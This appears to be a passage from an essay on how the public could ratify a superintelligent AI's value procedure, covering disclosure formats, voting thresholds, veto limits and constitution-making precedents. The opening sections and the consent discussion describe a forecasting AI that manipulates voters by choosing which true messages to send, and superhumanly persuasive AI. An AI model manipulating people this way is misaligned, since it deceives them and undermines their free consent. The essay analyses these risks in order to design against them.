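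Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, objected that the error might be philosophical, as questions about value procedures are, and that neither the reader nor the reader's AI might be able to detect it. Christiano replied that the attacker knows which messages it considered and rejected, while the defender sees only the one it sent. The defender can tell that the message pushes the reader towards a conclusion, but not whether an honest writer would have pushed as hard. A suspicious lean in one direction would become visible over a long series of messages, but a ballot guide appears only once, so there is no series to check.

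### Leaving the forecaster less to choose

The attacker in Christiano's example gains its power by selecting, so one remedy is for officials to fix the format before anyone computes the result, which leaves the forecasting system little to select. Suppose a bad outcome has a one-in-five chance of looking good on any given statistic. A forecaster who could choose from 20 independent statistics after seeing the result would find at least one that looks good 99% of the time. If the rules already name the statistic, the chance is 20%. Scientists, including Hackenburg and colleagues, publish their analysis plans before an experiment for the same reason.

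If the format includes examples, a public lottery can choose them. Suppose half the scenes in a bad future look pleasant. A forecaster could pick ten of those, but ten scenes drawn at random would all look pleasant only about once in a thousand times. The forecaster must commit to the complete forecast before the draw, because otherwise it could write pleasant scenes to match whatever was drawn. A lottery also doesn't filter out position information, so officials should draw only from material that doesn't identify a bloc.

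Neither remedy helps if the whole forecast is wrong. To detect such an error, voters need several forecasters, built by different teams from different models, that submit their reports before seeing one another's. If the reports disagree, voters will know that at least one is mistaken. Officials could also score the forecasters on predictions that can be checked within a year, although success over one year is weak evidence of accuracy over the next thousand. And if all the teams use similar training data, the forecasters may agree because they share an error.

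Each extra forecaster also makes the secret harder to keep. If each team has a 5% chance of leaking who wins, the chance that at least one of five independent teams leaks is 23%. Keeping the complete forecast lets auditors check the summary later, but the forecast can leak as long as it exists. A sealed computer that releases only the agreed figures would reduce the risk, but people would still have to trust whoever built it.

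### When silence gives the answer away

Suppose sellers can either prove their products' quality, on a scale from one to five, or stay silent. A seller with a five proves it. Buyers then know that silence means four or less, so a seller with a four does better to prove that too. This continues down the scale until only sellers with a one have nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this unravelling. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, trace it to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981.

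If officials could choose which true parts of a preview to publish, voters might treat each omission as bad news. Believers who found no mention of religion would assume it had died out.

Unravelling can stop early when the buyer faces a yes-or-no choice, as Titova and Zhang point out, because good sellers may not mind being confused with slightly worse ones as long as the buyer still buys. A vote is a yes-or-no choice. Suppose a value procedure is equally likely to be worth 10, 40, 60 or 80, and the fallback is worth 50. Voters who know nothing more expect 47.5 and reject the procedure. But designers of a procedure worth 40, 60 or 80 can all prove that it is worth at least 40, which raises the expected value to 60, so voters accept. Designers of a procedure worth 80 gain nothing by proving more, and voters who see only this true statement will approve a procedure worth 40 even though the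 fallback is better.

Titova and Zhang also compare a sender who chooses a provable message after learning the facts with one who commits to a disclosure rule beforehand. When the audience has two options and the possible facts vary finely enough, the sender can do equally well either way. A legal duty to publish only provable statements may therefore leave designers with as much influence over the audience as the power to choose the test would. Work on Bayesian persuasion shows that this influence is considerable, so it matters who writes the disclosure rule as well as when they write it.

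Real people may not draw the sceptical conclusion. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who vote once on a value procedure would get no feedback until it was too late. Some voters might therefore panic at a gap in the preview while others overlook it.

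Having an outsider fix the format in advance prevents both mistakes. If the rules forbid any mention of religion whatever the result, and officials cannot make exceptions, believers can infer nothing when religion isn't mentioned. A single announcement that "we can reassure religious voters" would destroy this protection, because believers would take the lack of such an announcement in any later vote as a warning.

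### Summaries that are harmless until combined

Two documents can together reveal the winner even if neither does alone. Suppose a welfare report reads: "One bloc gets 100 and has moved to the coast. The other two get 30 each and have stayed where they were." A separate environmental report states that most of today's city-dwellers have moved to the coast. Someone who reads both can tell that the city-dwellers win, even though the welfare report doesn't identify the bloc that moved and the environmental report doesn't show whether moving was good for them.

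Research on data privacy shows how general this problem is. In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a database that holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each of *n* people and reports how many people in a chosen group have a "yes". They proved that if the errors in these counts are much smaller than √*n*, someone who asks enough questions can reconstruct nearly the whole database. For a million people, √*n* is 1,000, so counts with errors much smaller than 0.1% of the population can reveal almost everyone's secret. The US Census Bureau later tested this kind of attack on its own 2010 statistics and, using only published tables, reconstructed records that exactly matched the confidential ones for 46% of the population.

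Statistical agencies now protect people's privacy by adding random errors to their figures. This works for individuals because one person hardly affects a national total. But a bloc may be a third of the population, so hiding whether it gets 100 or 30 would take errors tens of points wide. Errors that large would often also hide whether the procedure was any good.

Restricting what officials publish would be safer. They could test the whole package by swapping the blocs' results in the forecast and producing every document again. If any figure or sentence changes, the package contains position information. "100, 30, 30" would pass this test when the blocs are the same size. The environmental report would fail it, because a different bloc would be moving to the coast. The test has to cover every answer officials give during the campaign, because journalists could combine a late answer with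 everything already published.

### Blocs with forecasts of their own

Officials control only their own documents. A bloc with a capable AI and a copy of the program could run the procedure for itself.

Suppose the three blocs know that their procedure is sound, so one of them will gain and the other two will lose. Bloc A obtains a private forecast that it can prove is correct. If A is going to lose, it shows the proof to the other loser, and together they vote the procedure down. If A is going to win, it keeps quiet. But if B and C know that A has a forecast, they will infer from its silence that A will win, and they will vote no. The procedure therefore fails in both cases, just as it would under a full preview.

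If B and C think it more than one-third likely that A has a provable forecast, A's silence lowers their chances of winning below the two in seven they need to vote yes. Rumours of a forecast could therefore defeat a procedure even if no forecast existed.

The outcome depends heavily on whether the bloc can prove what it knows. If A were losing and had no proof, it would tell both of the others that they were losing too, whether or not it was true, so neither could believe it. They would learn only that A expected to lose, which would give each of them an even chance of winning and a stronger reason to vote yes. Publishing a commitment to the preview stops designers from altering it, but would also help anyone with a leaked copy prove that the copy was genuine.

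Designers could keep the program secret until after the vote, but then outside experts could not examine it for flaws. Drawing the binding seed in public after the vote is a better defence, but only for the part of the outcome that depends on chance.

### When only some voters know

Keeping most voters ignorant can be worse than telling everyone or telling no one, if a minority already knows it will gain. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) identified this mechanism in economic policy. In a hypothetical reform, 60% of voters would gain 5 each and 40% would lose 3 each, an average gain of 1.8. Two-thirds of the winners, or 40% of all voters, already know they will gain. The remaining 60% know only that a third of them will gain 5 and two-thirds will lose 3, so each expects to lose 0.33.

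| Who knows their position | What voters expect | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone expects +1.8 | Passes, all in favour |
| Only the 40% who are sure to gain | 40% expect +5, 60% expect −0.33 | Fails, 40 to 60 |
| Everybody | 60% expect +5, 40% expect −3 | Passes, 60 to 40 |

Everyone in this example is rational, indifferent to risk, and aware that most people would gain. Fernandez and Rodrik suggest that the same thing happened with free trade. Businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed opening their economies, but became the strongest defenders of free trade after authoritarian governments imposed it.

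Unequal ignorance can also get a bad policy approved. In another of their examples, 10% of people know they will gain 0.3, another 20% will gain the same but don't know it, and 70% will lose 0.067. Those who don't know their position expect to gain about 0.015, so everyone votes yes and most people regret it. Ciccone (1998), in *Resistance to reform*, adds that such reforms may last, because people move into the activities that benefit and then vote to keep them. Believers could not switch to the winning religion as easily as workers change industries, unless the AI changed their beliefs.

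Fernandez and Rodrik still expect uncertainty to favour the status quo overall, because people who accept a disappointing reform find out how they fare and can repeal it, but people who reject a good one don't find out what they missed. With a value procedure, accepting a bad one may be the more lasting mistake. People might be able to reconsider a procedure they rejected, but a superintelligence acting on an accepted one might leave them no way to repeal it.

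These results make it risky to hide positions when some voters can guess theirs. A bloc whose values are close to the designers' might be able to do so without a forecast. Officials could rescue the reform in the example above by telling all voters their positions, but in the three-bloc example the same announcement would defeat a procedure that all three blocs had wanted. Before choosing a format, officials would therefore have to find out how much each bloc already knows, perhaps by asking a sample of voters to bet on the outcome.

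### Voting before any forecast exists

The public could vote before there is anything to leak. This would put all the blocs in a similar position, at least if none of them can guess the result from the procedure's written principles. But voters would also know nothing about the procedure's flaws, so the three blocs would reject it, as they do whenever they vote blind.

The blocs could instead approve the procedure on condition that it later passes a specified test for flaws. If the test is perfect, conditional approval is worth as much to each bloc as learning about flaws before the vote. The test would have to be automatic. Otherwise, a bloc that found out in the meantime that it was losing would try to influence the examiners.

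A program complete enough to ratify is usually complete enough to run. If designers finish it before the vote, a bloc can try to forecast the result, but if they finish it afterward, they can still change what people approved. Designers could freeze the program before the vote but leave out an input it needs, such as a new survey of people's values that begins only after the vote. Blocs could still make private forecasts, though less reliably, because existing surveys show a good deal about what people value. They would also have a reason to answer the new survey strategically.

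### The informed-consent objection

If officials know which blocs will lose and ask for ratification without saying so, they withhold the fact that matters most to those blocs. In medicine, this would be a failure of informed consent, as when a surgeon tells a patient that one in three people die in an operation but knows that this patient will be one of them.

The complaint is weaker if no official has looked, which is a strong reason to vote early or to seal the forecast from officials as well as voters. Patients can also choose not to know. Some people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, decline the test that would tell them whether they will develop it. Voters might likewise agree to a format that hides their positions from them. A disclosure format is a design choice, and Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, ask designers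 of systems that summarise public opinion to make such choices explicit, so that people can judge whether they are legitimate and, where relevant, consent to them.

If 70% of voters agree to hide positions, however, the other 30% have not waived their own claim to know. Their complaint has some force, but officials cannot tell each voter only as much as he or she wants to know, because anything they tell one person may soon reach everyone. The electorate needs a single rule, and people who dislike it are in the same position as those who lose any vote on procedure. But this does not answer people who would lose their lives or their freedom, and officials who knew of such a result would have no good reason to hide it.

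Revel and Pénigaud raise an objection that better disclosure would not remove. They think a people's collective will is indeterminate, so an AI's account of it should guide discussion but never bind anyone. A supporter of ratification could reply that people are bound by the vote, not by the AI's account. But this reply depends on voters deciding freely.

The forum post *Legitimate Deliberation*, which proposes an alternative to CEV, observes that society does not recognise consent given in certain states, such as drunkenness. It similarly treats approval that an AI gets by manipulating people as illegitimate. By that standard, a voter who read the full preview but let a superhumanly persuasive AI explain it may have given less legitimate consent than one who knowingly agreed not to be told who would win.

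## How could the formats be combined in one vote?

Each format has a weakness that another can partly cover. Guarantees miss harms that nobody listed, a search that finds nothing proves little on its own, and results by rank depend on the AI's own measure of well-being. Nobody has combined the formats in a real vote, so the sequence below is only a suggestion, and its figures are invented.

1. The public agrees on conditions that every outcome must meet and on exactly what officials will publish.
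2. Designers freeze the program. Independent teams try to prove that it meets the conditions or, failing that, collect statistical evidence from many random seeds.
3. Other teams search for breaches.
4. Officials publish the results by rank for a large random sample of seeds.
5. The public votes.
6. If the vote passes, officials draw the binding seed in public.

The conditions come first because anyone who has already seen a result can choose conditions that suit it. Public argument at this stage also makes it harder for people to change their position later. The political theorist Jon Elster (2015), in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*, describes a "consistency constraint" that holds constitution writers to a principle they have defended, even when it stops serving them. Believers who had argued for a right to leave any community would find it hard to object when members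 of their own community left.

The proof comes before the search so that the searchers know where to look. They can skip whatever the proof covers, examine its assumptions, and look for harms that the conditions don't cover. If they find such a harm, officials can publish it and its frequency without naming any bloc.

The search comes before publication because a breach sends the program back for repair. Publishing results for a version that will never run would only create another chance for position information to leak. The draw comes last so that even a bloc with a private forecast can learn only the odds before the vote.

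### The three blocs, step by step

The blocs again have a fallback of 50, and the procedure has a 10% chance of a flaw that would leave each of them with 10. This time they don't know whether a sound procedure would bring them 100, 30 and 30 or 60, 60 and 20. They think the two outcomes are equally likely, which makes a sound procedure worth 50 on average. They agree on a floor of 15, which both sound outcomes meet and the flawed one does not. The flaw is a mistaken idea of well-being, so the AI's own forecast looks equally good with or without it.

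Suppose the checks in step 2 would expose 40% of flaws, the search would expose half of the rest, neither gives false alarms, and both find nothing.

| After this step | What voters have learned | Chance of a flaw | Expected value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conditions | The floor is 15 | 10% | 46 |
| 2. Proof and test runs | No breach found | 6.3% | 47.5 |
| 3. Search | No breach found | 3.2% | 48.7 |
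| 4. Results by rank | A sound outcome is 100, 30, 30 | 3.2% | 51.9 |

Each bloc still gives itself a one-in-three chance of winning, so all three vote yes. If the ranks had been 60, 60 and 20, accepting would have been worth 45.5, and all three would have voted no. Without steps 2 and 3, they would have rejected even ranks of 100, 30 and 30, as blind voters did in the original example.

After the draw, one bloc knows it will get 100 and the other two know they will get 30. The losers would repeal the decision if they could, so the vote has to be binding by then.

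Before it starts, the whole sequence is worth 50.9 to each bloc. If officials named the winners in step 4 and changed nothing else, it would be worth 47.9, because two blocs would vote down the 100, 30, 30 option and two would impose the 60, 60, 20 option on the third.

The main alternative is conditional approval, in which the public votes straight after step 1, before there is a forecast to leak, and the procedure takes effect only if it passes the checks. But the blocs would vote without seeing the ranks, and approval would be worth 48.8 to them, so they would refuse. They could add a condition that the reported average must exceed 50, which would bring the value back to 50.9. Even then, cautious and risk-neutral voters would have to agree on one standard in advance, and nobody could react to a harm the conditions didn't cover.

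### The hourglass model

Constitution writers also have to decide when to involve the public. In *The Optimal Design of a Constitution-Making Process*, Elster argues for an hourglass shape, in which the public debates widely before an assembly meets, a small group drafts the text out of view, and a referendum follows.

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) applies this model to AI. It proposes that each jurisdiction write an AI constitution, a set of principles that companies would have to use when training their most advanced models. Officials would first teach the public about AI, since few people know enough to contribute, and then collect ideas through hearings and online consultations. Experts, policymakers and representatives of affected groups would draft the text in private, where they could bargain and compromise. The public would then debate, refine and ratify the draft.

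In the six-step sequence, the conditions and the vote correspond to the wide ends of the hourglass, and the proof and the search correspond to its neck. However, Abiri's voters can read the whole constitution before they decide, while voters in the six-step sequence learn about the results but not who wins until after the vote.

In *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, Elster also suggests hiding who wins by delaying a new constitution for some years, so that its writers cannot know how it will affect them. He calls the idea "admittedly unrealistic". Drawing the seed after the vote would create similar uncertainty without the wait, to the extent that chance decides who wins.

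### Secrecy and publicity in real constitution-making

Elster's evidence for a private drafting stage comes mainly from two assemblies. The Philadelphia convention of 1787 met behind closed doors, and its delegates changed their minds during the debates. James Madison later said that if the debates had been public, members would have felt bound to stand by their first opinions and no constitution would have passed. The French assembly of 1789 met in public, and Elster has found no publicly expressed change of opinion in its more than 20,000 pages of records.

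Secrecy also protected self-interest. One Philadelphia delegate, Oliver Ellsworth, held federal debt but no state debt, and argued that the new government should take over federal debts only. Elster thinks an audience might have shamed him into including the states' debts. The teams that test a value procedure could also be self-interested, which is a reason to publish their methods and discussions later, without anything that identifies the winner.

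Elster himself calls the historical knowledge "mostly anecdotal", and larger studies have not settled it. In *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, Blount, Elkins and Ginsburg collected data on how countries adopted 460 constitutions. Those approved by referendum listed more rights, but they listed fewer once the researchers controlled for each constitution's date. The researchers suspect this is because powerful executives often write a constitution and then hold a referendum on it. They also describe research in Uganda, where citizens who took part in constitution-making were no more likely than others to support the resulting constitution.

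Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015), in *When Talk Trumps Text*, challenge the hourglass more directly. They studied 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011, and found that public participation in drafting had a much greater effect on later levels of democracy than participation in ratification. They conclude that a referendum is unlikely to make up for shutting citizens out at the start. But governments that already intend to democratise may be more likely to involve citizens early, which could explain part of the result. Eisenstadt and colleagues tested for this kind of bias, but it is hard to rule out with historical data.

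This evidence is about later democracy rather than catching a faulty AI, so it doesn't show which disclosure format works. It does suggest that organisers should put as much effort into getting public agreement on the conditions as into the final vote.

### How often may voters send a procedure back?

Bostrom would give a reviewer only a few vetoes. For an electorate, the number of vetoes matters less than the grounds on which voters may use them, as a simple model shows.

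Suppose one bloc's vote decides the result and the bloc can see its own payoff, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A veto replaces that payoff with an independent draw from the same range. Without the power to veto, the bloc expects 0.5. If it can veto once, it keeps a first payoff above 0.5 and vetoes anything lower. Half the time it keeps a payoff that averages 0.75, and half the time it draws again and expects 0.5, so overall it expects 0.625.

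The same reasoning works for any number of vetoes. If drawing again is worth *v*, the bloc vetoes payoffs below *v*, which happens with probability *v*. Otherwise, it keeps a payoff that averages (1 + *v*)/2. One more veto therefore raises its expected payoff to

*v* × *v* + (1 − *v*) × (1 + *v*)/2 = (1 + *v*²)/2

Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.625, 0.695 and 0.742. The lecture slides in George Mason University's *Optimal Stopping* derive the same formula for someone selling a house who must immediately accept or refuse each offer. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) shows that when the number of draws *n* is large, the expected payoff is about 2/*n* below the best possible payoff. With 99 vetoes, the bloc could expect about 0.98.

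If the three blocs' payoffs always add up to 1.5, the other two together lose whatever the bloc with the veto gains. The table compares vetoes that the bloc may use freely with vetoes it may use only when an outcome breaks an agreed condition. The assumed share of outcomes that break the condition is 10%, whatever the deciding bloc's payoff.

| Vetoes allowed | Free vetoes: deciding bloc expects | Free vetoes: each other bloc expects | Breach-only vetoes: each bloc expects from an outcome that passes | Chance that every draw is a breach |
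|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.438 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.695 | 0.402 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.742 | 0.379 | 0.5 | 0.01% |

If voters get a full preview and can veto for any reason, the deciding bloc can keep vetoing until it gets the outcome it likes best. Allowing vetoes only for breaches makes the process less likely to end without an acceptable outcome, and it does not favour anyone.

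This depends on the conditions being clear. If the bloc could find an arguable breach in half of all outcomes, regardless of its payoff from them, a single "breach-only" veto would give it half the gain of a free veto, raising its expected payoff to 0.5625. Someone other than the blocs should therefore decide whether a breach has occurred.

South Africa used this arrangement in 1996. An elected assembly wrote the country's new constitution, which could not take effect until the Constitutional Court certified that it complied with principles in the interim constitution of 1993. The Court could consider only that question, as South African History Online explains. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *The Constitutional Court's First Ruling*, the judges unanimously refused certification on 6 September and identified the features that violated the principles. The assembly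 passed an amended text five weeks later, and ConstitutionNet's *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* records that the Court certified it. Unlike the South African judges, who reviewed a finished text, judges of a value procedure would often have to rule on a forecast.

Even breach-only vetoes need a limit, because designers can also keep submitting versions until one passes. If the checks expose 90% of flawed programs and each result is independent, designers who submit four flawed versions have a 34% chance of getting at least one through. Before a retest, designers should have to show what caused the earlier breach and how they removed the cause.

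### How many votes should acceptance need?

When several blocs share the decision, each has less freedom to search for an option it prefers. *Search by Committee* (Albrecht, Anderson and Vroman, 2007) models a group that examines options one at a time and stops when enough members vote to accept one. Each member sees only what the option is worth to them. Members settle for less than a lone chooser would, because the others may later accept an option they dislike or reject one they want. Requiring unanimity is best for the group if its members are patient enough.

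Patience can make unanimity better than majority rule for three blocs. In a calculation where each bloc's payoff is an independent draw between 0 and 1, each bloc expects 0.563 under majority rule and 0.531 under unanimity with one veto. With unlimited vetoes, and if delay does not reduce payoffs, the expected payoff levels off at about 0.71 under majority rule but approaches 1 under unanimity, because the blocs can wait for an outcome that suits them all. In experiments with three-person groups, *Voting Rules in Sequential Search by Committees* likewise found that unanimity always produced the best results for the group.

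Rival blocs may have no such outcome to wait for. If every draw gives one of three blocs 100 and the other two 30, those two will veto it under a full preview, however many draws there are. Requiring unanimity would only give the third bloc the power to refuse as well.

If voters see only ranks, the three blocs have the same information and vote alike, so the threshold makes no difference. The threshold matters once position information leaks. If voters learn that the blocs' chances of winning are 60%, 30% and 10%, the sound procedure still passes by majority, against the third bloc's wishes. Requiring support from every bloc would protect the third one, but would also let one bloc defeat a sound procedure because of a false rumour.

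### What a poor fallback does

A ballot should state what happens if voters say no. Blount, Elkins and Ginsburg note that in Ecuador's 1978 referendum, a "no" was a vote for the 1945 constitution. When people vote on a value procedure, the alternative may be much vaguer, such as whatever AI a rival builds next.

In the shopping model, a poor fallback has little effect until the vetoes run out. Suppose the deciding bloc can reject the last draw and take a fallback worth *f*. Its expected payoff is then (1 + *f*²)/2, which is 0.58 if *f* is 0.4 and 0.505 if *f* is 0.1. If three more draws remain after the current one, the expected payoffs are 0.762 and 0.743. A poor fallback would therefore do little to stop a bloc from using free vetoes to shop.

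At a single final vote, the effect is much larger. If the three blocs' fallback falls from 50 to 25, even blocs that expect to lose will accept a split of 100, 30 and 30, because they would get 30 instead of 25. Officials could then publish the winner's name and the procedure would still pass. But voters who know only the ranks would also accept up to a 65% chance of a flaw, compared with 7.7% before, so designers could win approval with little testing if they made the fallback look bad enough.

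The right to send a procedure back can restore the incentive to test. Suppose a procedure has a 40% chance of a flaw. Accepting it is worth 36 to voters, so they will accept if their only alternative is worth 25. But if they could demand better evidence and get a procedure worth 51.9, minus 5 for the delay, they would do better to wait. The conditions in step 1 should therefore include a standard of evidence, such as a chance of a flaw below 5%, so that an insufficiently tested procedure counts as a breach.
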